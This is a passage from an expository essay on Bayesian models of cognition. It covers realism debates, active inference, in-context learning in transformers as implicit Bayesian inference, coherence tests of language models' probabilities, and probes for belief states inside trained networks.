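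These results also do not separate beliefs from goals. Correct turns in both directions earned water, so turning toward the likelier side had the higher expected payoff, and some of the signal could reflect that payoff. Findling and colleagues accept that others might call the signal motor preparation or attention in some regions, but argue that its properties matter more than its name. Varying only the rewards, as experimenters have done with people, would help to separate belief from expected payoff.

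### Useful tools or approximate truths

Philosophers disagree about how far such evidence could justify calling the brain Bayesian. Realists think a successful Bayesian model is at least approximately true of the mind, while instrumentalists regard it as a tool for predicting and organising data.

Several years before these recordings, Colombo and Seriès defended instrumentalism about the models of the time in *Bayes in the Brain. On Bayesian Modelling in Neuroscience*. Their main example is a 2002 experiment in which Ernst and Banks asked people to judge by sight, touch, or both which of two ridges was taller. A Bayesian observer weights each sense by the inverse of its variance. If touch alone has a variance of 4 and sight a variance of 1, sight should get 80% of the weight and the combined judgement should have a variance of 0.8. People's combined judgements came very close to this rule's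 predictions.

Colombo and Seriès accept the result but point out that Ernst and Banks measured only performance, and that a person could perform equally well using a look-up table learned from rewards. They also object that the model's assumptions had little basis in evidence about people. Ernst and Banks assumed that all heights were equally likely beforehand and that the penalty for an error grew with its square. Squared error makes the mathematics easy, but Ernst and Banks gave no empirical reason to think that people penalise errors this way. A loss function chosen for convenience is not evidence of a person's goals, however well the model fits.

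Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, reply that instrumentalism misdescribes Bayesian research, in which an optimal model is only the starting point. Researchers adjust the model to fit actual behaviour, then use it to form hypotheses about algorithms and neurons. Zednik and Jäkel concede that the adjustments are rather unprincipled, and expect different researchers to reach conflicting explanations. Colombo and Seriès also leave room for realism, if Bayesian models come to predict both performance and the features of neural mechanisms. The monkey and mouse recordings are a first step towards such models.

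Rescorla argues for realism from how people's responses change. In one virtual-reality study, people had to keep track of how far they had travelled. Their estimates drifted towards the average of the distances used in that session, although they got no feedback after a few training trials. A prior over distances that shifts to match recent experience would easily explain the drift. Learning from rewards cannot explain it, since there were no rewards. The philosopher Ned Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla responds that this is only a possibility until somebody turns it into a model that explains the data equally well.

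Block also points to pea plants. Experimenters split each plant's roots between a pot with a steady nutrient level and one with a variable level but the same average. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful and in the variable pot when they were scarce. This pattern maximizes expected utility for a suitable utility function, yet a plant has no nervous system in which to store probabilities. Rescorla agrees that the plants have no beliefs, but sees no threat to realism about perception. Nobody has proposed a particular prior or likelihood for pea roots, whereas those in the best models of perception explain several different illusions at once.

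Rescorla asked instrumentalists for a specific account of how a prior changes. The running average of recent choices in the mice is such an account, and it involves no Bayesian updating. A similar average of recent distances could produce the drift in the virtual-reality study. But in both cases the average still functions as a prior when the animal or person combines it with new evidence. Realism about the prior can therefore still be defensible even if the brain does not arrive at that prior by Bayesian updating.

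Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend agnosticism. They deny that the Bayesian approach is simpler, more unifying or more rational than other ways of explaining how minds handle uncertainty, and they consider it contentious whether the evidence favours it overall. If they are right, a Bayesian model's good fit is a weak reason to believe it, because a rival might fit equally well. They are criticising philosophers who build a whole theory of mind on these models, so one can share their agnosticism and still accept that a particular signal in a mouse's brain behaves like a prior.

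### Two separate questions

Most of these arguments treat a realist as someone who believes in a Bayesian mechanism. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, think this runs two questions together. A model can describe only inputs and outputs, as a "black box", or it can describe the processing in between. For either kind of model, we can then ask whether it states facts about the world or is merely useful. Applied to the ridge experiment, this gives four positions:

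| | Realist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | People really do weight sight and touch by their reliability, by whatever means | The weighting formula is a handy summary of the judgements |
| Mechanistic model | Neurons carry the reliability of each sense, and the brain uses it | It is useful to talk as if neurons carried it |

Williams and Drayson defend the top-left position by comparing it with an explanation from biology. Some cicadas emerge in cycles of a prime number of years. Biologists explain this by showing that prime periods coincide least often with the life cycles of other species. This explanation includes no mechanism inside the cicada, but few biologists would call it a convenient fiction.

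This seems right, and it makes the behavioural reading more respectable than its critics allow, though no more informative about new conditions.

### Approximate inference without rationality

Even those who believe the brain has Bayesian mechanisms should be careful about calling it "approximately" Bayesian. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy concludes that even successful models of this kind would not show that people reason as they should about what is true, because most current models replace Bayes' rule with an algorithm that needs less computation.

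The main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. It runs rough physical simulations with slightly different guesses about where the blocks are, and counts how often the tower falls. The model's designers estimate that people run between three and seven simulations, far fewer than an engineer would. Suppose the right probability of a fall, given what the person can see, is 60%. Someone who runs three simulations and goes with the majority has about a 35% chance of predicting that the tower will stand. If another outcome has a 5% probability, there is a 77% chance that none of five simulations will produce it.

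People also make logical errors in these tasks. In one experiment, they judged it more probable that a tower would collapse with its red blocks landing in front of its blue ones than that it would collapse at all. Supporters of the simulation model suggest that this happens because people sometimes simulate only part of the scene. Levy argues that even if this explanation is correct, it describes a fallacy.

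Levy also objects to the weaker claim that such a mind is "approximately Bayesian". A physicist who runs a simulation deliberately trades accuracy for speed, or uses a method that comes very close to the right answer under known conditions. Usually neither is true of the person looking at the blocks. The algorithm is an approximation when engineers use it properly, but running it a few times does not make a mind approximately rational.

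The objection succeeds against the normative reading but mostly does not affect the mechanistic one. A brain that drew three samples from a posterior would contain a recognisably Bayesian process, and we could predict its errors from the number of samples. Some psychologists answer objections like Levy's by changing the standard to whether people make the best use of limited time and computing power. Levy replies that the best use of a resource depends on what it is for, so the new standard already includes a utility function.

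### Friston and the meaning of "as if"

The free energy principle, most closely associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is far more general than any of these models. According to Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, it began as a unified theory of the brain, and its supporters later extended it to explain how all living things avoid falling into disorder.

*The Physics of 'As If'* defends the principle against the complaint that it describes only an idealised brain. Friston starts from a boundary between the inside and outside of a system, which influence each other only through that boundary. Friston holds that the activity inside can be read as inference about the causes of what happens at the boundary. The system behaves "as if" it had a generative model, a probability distribution over its sensations and their hidden causes, made up of a prior and a likelihood.

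Friston uses "as if" to mean a mathematical equivalence rather than a loose comparison. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and at that scale the description is exact, but someone planning a landing needs to know about craters. Friston claims that inference can likewise be an exact description of large groups of neurons at a suitable scale. More specific theories, including the Bayesian brain, require further simplifying assumptions.

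Michael Kirchhoff, whose book Friston was discussing, gives a more modest account in *Response to Karl Friston*. He considers the free energy principle valid in the same sense as Galileo's law of equal heights, which holds in an idealised model. This does not discredit the principle. On either account, the equivalence is too general to provide the kind of evidence that the mouse recordings do. If every system with the right kind of boundary can be read as performing inference, learning that a brain can be read this way does not tell us which prior it has or whether any signal inside it carries one.

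### Preferences written as priors

Active inference, a theory of action that Friston and colleagues developed from the free energy principle, extends the Bayesian description to goals. The modeller represents the outcomes an agent prefers as outcomes it expects, giving them high prior probability instead of using a separate loss function. The agent then acts to make its observations match this prior.

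In a common version, the agent picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of two terms. One term, the ambiguity, is high when the agent's observations would tell it little about the state of the world. The other, the risk, measures how far the outcomes that the agent forecasts are from the ones it prefers. If Q(o | a) is the forecast probability of outcome o after action a, and P(o) is the preferred prior, then:

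risk = the sum over outcomes of Q(o | a) × ln[Q(o | a) / P(o)]

Suppose a controller can switch a heater on or off, and an accurate thermometer reports whether the room is warm or cold. Since the thermometer leaves no ambiguity, only the risk matters. The controller predicts an 80% chance of a warm room with the heater on and 30% with it off. The table gives the risk, in nats, under two priors.

| Action | Forecast chance of warm | Risk if the prior for warm is 0.9 | Risk if the prior for warm is 0.1 |
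|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Heater off | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

The controller with the first prior switches the heater on, and the one with the second leaves it off. Both make the same forecasts, follow the same rule and are Bayesian in the active inference sense, but their goals are opposite. A modeller can write any set of preferences over a finite list of outcomes in this form by making each outcome's prior probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. "Bayesian" then covers goals by definition, and knowing that an agent is Bayesian in this sense doesn't tell us what its goals are.

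The formula adds something to ordinary decision theory because it rewards matching the prior, not just reaching the preferred outcome. Suppose the controller with a prior of 0.9 for warm could use a second heater that always warms the room. The risk would be 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the unreliable heater, so the controller would choose the unreliable one. An agent that only wanted the best chance of a warm room would choose the second heater. An experimenter could test this prediction, but only after specifying a prior for the agent.

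Without that step, a description in terms of beliefs and preferences can fit anything. Rescorla adapts an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a lectern stays still because it wants to be in the best place in the universe and believes it is already there. The description fits perfectly, but physics explains why the lectern does not move.

An observer who sees the heater come on and knows the controller's forecasts can infer that its prior for warm is above about 0.56. Without the forecasts, the observer can't even tell whether the controller prefers warm or cold, because a controller that prefers cold but has its two forecasts reversed will also switch the heater on.

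As with the two smoke alarms, correcting the controllers' beliefs would distinguish them, because only the one that prefers the cold would then switch the heater off. To predict this, the observer has to know which of a controller's "priors" are forecasts and which are preferences, because evidence should change only the forecasts. After a week of cold readings with the heater on, a controller should expect less heat from its heater. If the same readings also lowered its prior for a warm room, it would start to prefer the cold.

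## Transformers that learn from examples in their prompt

In active inference, an agent's priors can include its preferences. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, is simpler because the model's score depends only on how well it predicts what comes next in a text.

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and output a probability for each possible next token. They can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. For example, after a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, the 2020 model GPT-3 predicted "Polish" as the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was". Researchers call this in-context learning, and many explain it as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt contains.

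### Why log loss rewards Bayesian forecasts

The coin-flip network from the first section, trained on coins of every bias, shows where this explanation comes from. Take every training sequence that starts with the same four flips, three heads and then a tail. A few come from coins that favour tails, but more come from coins that favour heads, and overall two-thirds of them have heads as the fifth flip. After four flips the network has no way to tell these sequences apart, so it must give heads the same probability q in all of them. Its average log loss on the fifth flip is:

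−(2/3) × ln q − (1/3) × ln(1 − q)

The expected log loss is lowest, at 0.637 nats, when q is two-thirds, which is the posterior predictive probability. A network that repeated the observed frequency of three-quarters would have an expected loss of 0.654 nats.

The same holds for any mixture of tasks. If p is the posterior predictive after some sequence and q is the network's forecast, then:

average log loss of q = average log loss of p + the sum over outcomes of p × ln(p / q)

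The last term has the same form as the risk in active inference, but here p comes from the data, not from anyone's preferences. The term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The posterior predictive is therefore the only forecast that minimises the training loss, as Feder and Urbanke (2026) explain in *Learning Source Structure*. Nobody has to give the network a prior or Bayes' rule. The prior is how often each task appears in the training data.

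This argument supports only the normative reading of "Bayesian". A real network may fall short of the best forecast, and may do something else on unfamiliar sequences.

### Inferring a hidden concept

In-context learning was still puzzling in 2021 because prompts made of examples look so little like ordinary text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a hidden concept runs through each training document. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to work out the concept from the opening sentences. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same ability should let the model infer the task.

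A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", however, so the joins between examples are misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still converges on the best answer if each example carries more information about the concept than the joins can obscure. Suppose each example is three times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, while each join can favour the rival by a factor of up to two. The odds then grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per example, or more than 3,000-fold after 20 examples.

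The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept appeared in training. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training real networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when the training text had only one concept. In-context learning failed when the prompts used concepts absent from the training text.

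Some results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, although the order of independent examples carries no information about the task. An older type of network, the LSTM, reached 96% accuracy in one setting where the largest transformer reached 85%, even though the transformer was slightly better at predicting ordinary text from the same source. So two networks can be about equally close to the Bayesian optimum on their training distribution but differ considerably in their accuracy on prompts.

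### Separating the model's error from the task's uncertainty

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's answer and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian.

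For example, suppose a model has to estimate the slope of a line through the origin. The slopes in training come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in each observation also has variance 1. The prompt contains four observations at x = 1, whose y values average 0.5. The posterior for the slope has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20. A model that answers 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.21, of which only 0.01 is the Bayes gap. Better pretraining could remove that 0.01. The other 0.20 will fall only if the prompt contains more observations, and a total of nine would halve it.

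This equation holds for any predictor, including one that ignores its prompt, so it doesn't show that in-context learning is Bayesian, despite the paper's title. Wakayama and Suzuki's stronger result is a proof that the Bayes gap shrinks as the number and length of training prompts grow, down to a limit set by the size of the network. The proof covers a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight and finds the best available fit to its training data. In experiments with a more standard transformer, a formula combining the number and length of prompts explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% or less for either alone.

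Wakayama and Suzuki also show that if the inputs change after training, for instance because the values of x come from a different range, the Bayes gap grows by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change. But this guarantee holds only if the mixture of tasks stays the same, and in-context learning would be most useful on new tasks.

### Two priors for the same slope

To predict what a Bayesian model will do with a new task, we need to know its prior. If training had included only two slopes, −1 and +1, equally often, the same four observations would be about 55 times as likely under +1 as under −1, so the posterior probability of +1 would be 0.98. The Bayesian estimate is the average of the two slopes weighted by their posterior probabilities, which would be 0.96, compared with 0.40 under the standard normal prior.

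Both answers are correct applications of Bayes' rule. More evidence will not make them agree, because a slope that has zero probability under the prior will still have zero probability after any amount of data. If 100 observations at x = 1 still averaged 0.5, the estimate from the normal prior would be 0.495, while the estimate from the two-slope prior would be almost exactly 1.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which kind of prior transformers learn. In each task, the transformer had to infer eight slopes from up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew a fixed list of tasks from a normal distribution, trained a transformer on that list, and compared it with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior that contains only the listed tasks. The generalising predictor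 has the full normal distribution as its prior, so it can also handle tasks not on the list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising predictor. The effect of training on more sequences per task changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, the extra sequences made the transformer more like the memorising predictor, while above it they made the transformer more like the generalising predictor, even on the training tasks.

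The result above the threshold is surprising because the memorising predictor always has the lowest possible training loss. The transformer gave up a little accuracy on its training tasks but solved new ones almost optimally. It also beat a version of the memorising predictor whose prior Raventós and colleagues had smoothed around each listed task by the amount that helped most, so approximate memorisation doesn't explain its success on new tasks.

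Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the optimum for the training tasks. Calling the transformer close to Bayesian with a broader prior would be just as accurate. Nobody could have inferred that broader prior from the training objective, which favoured a prior limited to the training tasks. The threshold also depended on details unrelated to the tasks. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, lowered the threshold further.

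### Recovering a transformer's prior

If the training data do not settle the prior, researchers can try to recover it from the trained model, but they need more than a single prediction. Suppose two models both give heads a 50% chance on the first flip of a new coin. One has learned from fair coins, and the other from coins that always land the same way, half of them on heads and half on tails. The two models have very different priors even though their first predictions are identical.

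*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) distinguishes such models by letting them generate long sequences. The model gives a probability that the next flip is heads, a computer draws a flip with that probability and adds it to the prompt, and the process repeats. In 100 flips, the fair-coin model will produce about 50 heads in every run, while the other will produce either 100 heads or none. The share of heads in each run is approximately a sample from the model's prior over biases. If each run begins with some real observations, the samples come from the model's posterior.

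Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a transformer trained on coins with every bias equally likely. The recovered prior was close to the true one, and the posterior recovered after a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros was close to the correct one. They then repeated the regression experiment. With eight training tasks, the recovered prior clustered around those tasks. With more tasks, the transformer's posterior moved from the memorising predictor's towards the generalising predictor's, as Raventós and colleagues had found from predictions alone.

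The length of training also mattered. With 32 tasks, the transformer first came close to the generalising predictor and later moved towards the memorising one. Two models with the same architecture and training tasks could therefore respond differently to a new task because one had trained for longer.

The method was less successful when the regression transformer with eight training tasks received a prompt from a new task. The recovered posterior matched neither Bayesian predictor. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the transformer behaved like neither predictor or the method failed, as it does if the model's generated sequences don't settle into a regular pattern. They also do not know whether the method would work on large language models.

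Recovering a prior and a posterior that are consistent with each other is a stricter test than comparing single predictions, but it still tests only behaviour. Researchers have to probe the network's internal states to find out whether it stores a posterior.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar sequences

When researchers know the prior, a Bayesian model can predict a transformer's mistakes as well as its successes. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on several kinds of artificial sequence, drawing new parameters for every sequence so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise. They worked out how a Bayesian with the same prior would behave in conditions that never arose in training.

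In one kind of sequence, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently of each other. The table matching tokens to pairs stayed the same during training, so the transformer could learn it. For the test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the table. A Bayesian predictor whose prior allows only the old table will keep making errors however long the sequence is. They calculated that its predictions would end up about 2.24 bits per token worse than those of a predictor given the new rules. On the sequences they used, after 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was 2.30 bits per token worse and the transformer was 2.31 bits worse. With a gap of that size, the correct next token typically gets about a fifth of the probability that the predictor given the new rules assigns it.

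Another test looked at predictions after tokens that appear for the first time in a sequence, when the transformer has not yet seen what usually follows them. In one family of sequences, some tokens are more likely to come next whatever the current token is. A transformer trained on that family beat uniform guessing by 0.79 bits. A second family has no such shared pattern, and a transformer trained on it did almost no better than uniform guessing. The Bayesian predictor for each family behaves like the transformer trained on that family.

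This is good evidence for the behavioural reading, and it extends beyond the training conditions, which is rare. The result still depends on network size. In a harder version of the paired-symbol sequences, the table was hidden and changed every time. Two-layer transformers had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.04 for both the Bayesian predictor and larger transformers with more training. All the networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 26 million adjustable weights. The figures are also averages, which can hide large errors on rare inputs. Feder and Urbanke are also careful about mechanism, writing that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

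### Do large language models change their minds coherently?

Nobody can write down the prior for a large language model, because the text it learned from does not come with a list of tasks. Researchers instead check whether the model meets conditions that every Bayesian must meet, whatever the prior.

One condition, which statisticians call the martingale property, is that a Bayesian may expect new evidence to change a probability but cannot expect it to raise or lower that probability on average. At the clinic in the first section, a patient's chance of disease goes from 1% to 9% after a positive test, or to 0.1% after a negative one. About 10% of results are positive, so the weighted average of the two figures is 1% again.

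Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models violated this property in simple artificial tasks, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same problem in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the model's probabilities, averaged over many runs, should stay the same. Instead, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised.

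The unusual prompt seems to have disrupted the model's answers, which may explain the drift. On one set of questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when told to answer repeatedly. When Kim and colleagues put five independently generated answers in the prompt first, most of the drift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%. They also note that stable probabilities are necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient. A model that gave option A a 60% chance whatever its prompt contained would have stable probabilities but would learn nothing from the prompt.

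Beliefs can also shift while a model reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that models expressed at different stages of their written reasoning, as rated by another model. If the models were Bayesian, their starting belief would not predict the direction of the change, but in 51 of 54 set-ups, models that leaned one way at the start tended to lean further that way later. The effect was small at each step. On questions about values, a model that started at 90% moved up by about 8 percentage points more per step than one that started at 10%. On forecasting questions, set-ups that departed further from the Bayesian standard also had less accurate forecasts.

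He et al. call this pattern "belief entrenchment", but models could also produce it by being too hesitant in their opening sentences and then stating the view they should have given at once. Both behaviors depart from Bayesian updating, though only entrenchment is stubbornness. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are well behind current ones.

### Do their probabilities fit together?

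A different kind of test checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and a 90% chance that a claim is true if the source is careful and 50% if it is not. These probabilities imply a 78% chance that the claim is true. If the model answers 70% when asked directly, its probabilities are incoherent.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models questions like these, using a separate conversation for each probability. The table shows the average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities, and the average error in the direct answer. Both are in log odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

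| Model | Gap between direct and implied answers | Error in the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Some of the remaining gaps came from how the questions were worded. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but when Potash rephrased the question, GLM's gap mostly changed at random, while much of Gemini's stayed the same.

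GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were about four times as large as its gaps, so its probabilities were often consistent with each other but wrong. Some of this error was unavoidable because many questions used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Still, within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so incoherence is a useful warning sign when nobody knows the right answer.

Coherence also varies with the kind of question and with how researchers read out the probabilities. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, a mistake that people often make. But when a probability should have risen steadily with the strength of some cause, the model got the order wrong in 29% of comparisons. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B gave to a statement and its negation, which should add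 up to 1, were off by 0.29 when taken from the model's first output token and by 0.12 when the model stated them in words. Both sets of probabilities come from the same weights, so it is not obvious which set should count as the model's belief.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models, however, calculated exact posteriors in an invented protein-classification task, and those that could run code closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. A model that writes a program to apply Bayes' rule satisfies the mechanistic reading, because the code contains the prior and likelihood. But this is evidence only about what the model can do when a problem calls for explicit calculation. The model may not weigh evidence this way when it answers a casual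 question.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models that received evidence over several turns of a conversation. Improvements in inferring a hidden quantity did not reliably improve predictions of the outcomes that depended on it. A Bayesian forecasts those outcomes from its posterior over the hidden quantity, so a better posterior should produce better forecasts.

The strongest models are now nearly coherent on short, self-contained questions, but this is limited evidence of how they will behave in new conditions. The two-slope predictor and the normal-prior predictor would both score perfectly on every coherence test described here, even though they would answer the same question with 0.96 and 0.40 respectively.

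### Prediction as the only objective

In the experiments with artificial sequences, the training objective was prediction by design. It affected the transformers' answers, but they weren't trying to achieve it. In the slope example, 0.96 is the compromise with the lowest expected squared error, even though the two-slope prior doesn't allow that slope. If training had scored estimates of the slope by absolute error instead, the same posterior would have led to an answer of exactly 1. An observer who still assumed squared error would misread the beliefs, as with the two smoke alarms, and take that answer as a sign of complete certainty.

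The regression experiments also make it hard to treat the training objective as the transformer's own goal. Above the threshold, the transformers did slightly worse than they could have on the tasks they were trained on, and much better than the memorising predictor on tasks they were never trained on. Someone who assumed that the transformers wanted to minimise their training loss would have predicted both results poorly.

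None of the tests of drift or coherence offered the models a choice with anything at stake, so they are not evidence for or against a learned goal. Filbry and colleagues came closest to offering such a choice, because their models also chose which questions to ask in a guessing game about animals and which experiments to run on the invented proteins. A good choice in these tasks is the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. But the models got that aim from the prompt, much as the people who tried to catch hidden octopuses got theirs from the instructions.

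## Belief states inside trained predictors and bandit agents

Researchers test whether a network stores a posterior by using artificial tasks in which they can calculate the correct posterior after every observation, then looking for it in the network's internal states. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) applies this method both to systems that choose actions and to systems that only predict.

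### Agents trained on bandit tasks

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, called arms after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Each arm has its own fixed probability of paying out. In the simplest version, a computer draws the two probabilities at the start of each episode, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and hides them from the agent. The agent then makes 20 pulls, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. Since it learns about an arm only by pulling it, it sometimes has to pass up the arm with the better record to learn more about the other.

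Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on two-armed bandit tasks. Training adjusted the weights to increase the total reward per episode, with each step of delay reducing a reward's value by 5%. The weights stay fixed after training, so the agent has to keep whatever it learns about a new pair of arms in its memory. The researchers also trained LSTMs to minimize log loss on ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting flips of a coin with an unknown bias.

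A Bayes-optimal agent for this bandit needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. These counts determine the posterior for each arm, and a standard calculation gives each arm a score that includes the value of what the agent would learn from another pull. Several policies can earn the same reward, so the researchers compared the bandit agents by expected reward, not by their individual choices. In the prediction tasks, they compared the forecasts directly. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal systems in all 14 tasks. The match persisted when episodes ran for 30 steps instead of 20.

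As with the transformers, an observer who knows the prior can also predict mistakes. In another of the bandit tasks, the first arm's payout probability averages two-thirds and the second's averages one-third. Suppose somebody swapped the arms after training, a test the researchers didn't run. A Bayesian with the old prior would start on the wrong arm. If it considered only the next pull, it would switch after four losses in a row, when its estimate for that arm had fallen to 2/7, below the 1/3 it expected from the other. An observer who saw only those first pulls could easily conclude that the agent preferred to lose.

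### Whether one system can simulate another

Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the two systems using a test from theoretical computer science. They split each system into an update rule, which combines the old memory with a new observation, and an output rule, which turns memory into a forecast or an action. One system simulates another if the second system's memory states can be translated into memory states of the first so that, given the same observations, the first passes through the translated states and produces the same outputs.

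The researchers trained a small network to translate between the LSTM's memory and the Bayesian's counts, then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed. Translating the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian's counts worked well. But when they wrote translated Bayesian states into the LSTM, its outputs sometimes differed clearly from the optimal ones.

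Their explanation is that the LSTM keeps distinctions that a Bayesian drops. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both leave the Bayesian with a count of two heads and one tail, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states. A translation from the LSTM's states to the Bayesian's can merge two such states into one, but a translation in the other direction can't split one state into two.

The direction that worked shows that researchers can recover the counts from the LSTM's memory, and that a Bayesian acting on those counts would behave like the LSTM. It does not show that the LSTM's own output depends on them. The other direction, which sometimes failed, is closer to a causal test because the LSTM itself has to act from a state that the researchers have written. The failures are hard to interpret because the researchers set the rest of the LSTM's memory to its average value, which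 may have disrupted the LSTM.

Untrained networks give another reason for caution, because in the bandit tasks the researchers could often translate an untrained LSTM's states about as closely as a trained one's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network sends almost every history to a different state. Its memory would then work as a full record of events, and a flexible enough translator could do the counting. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a proposal for testing claims about a transformer's internal states, guards against this by comparing the trained network with an untrained one and by requiring that changing the proposed state change the forecasts as predicted.

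### Belief-state geometry in transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for posteriors in transformers. The residual stream is the running total of activations to which each layer adds its results. The training data came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The paper uses "belief state" to mean the posterior over the hidden states for an observer who knows the Markov model but sees only the tokens.

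One example is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the pattern, and sees 0 and then 1, knows that the random bit comes next. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token therefore has a 50% chance of being a 1 in both cases. But the token after that is certain to be a 0 in the first case, and has a 75% chance of being a 1 in the second. A predictor that kept only its next-token forecast would lose this difference and predict the later token less accurately.

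With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates each probability as a weighted sum of 64 activations. They fitted the probe on 20% of the examples, and it reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the examples and refitted the probe, it put every point near the centre of the triangle.

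Mess3 is a poor test of whether the transformer stores more than its next-token forecast. In Mess3, a linear formula converts belief states into next-token probabilities and back, so we can't use a linear probe to distinguish between them.

A second process gives better evidence. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token forecast. The distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next token. The probe had to combine activations from every layer to recover this information. Shai and colleagues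 acknowledge that they did not test whether the transformer uses it for Bayesian updating.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to six open language models not trained on such sequences. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, chosen because the language models could predict them well. In the last quarter of the prompt, linear probes recovered the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and the language model. Targeted changes to the part of the activations the probes identified left the forecasts about as accurate as the untouched model's. Substituting an unrelated belief state made the forecasts much worse, so the models' outputs depend on this part of their activations.

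However, the outputs did not make full use of it. Across the four families of process, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically forecast about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. A separate probe trained on the model's activations usually forecast better than the model itself, so judging the model by its best probe would overestimate how close its behaviour was to the Bayesian optimum.

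### Removing parts of a transformer

Researchers can study the whole calculation in a small transformer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks where every sequence has a new hidden rule, so memorising old sequences doesn't help.

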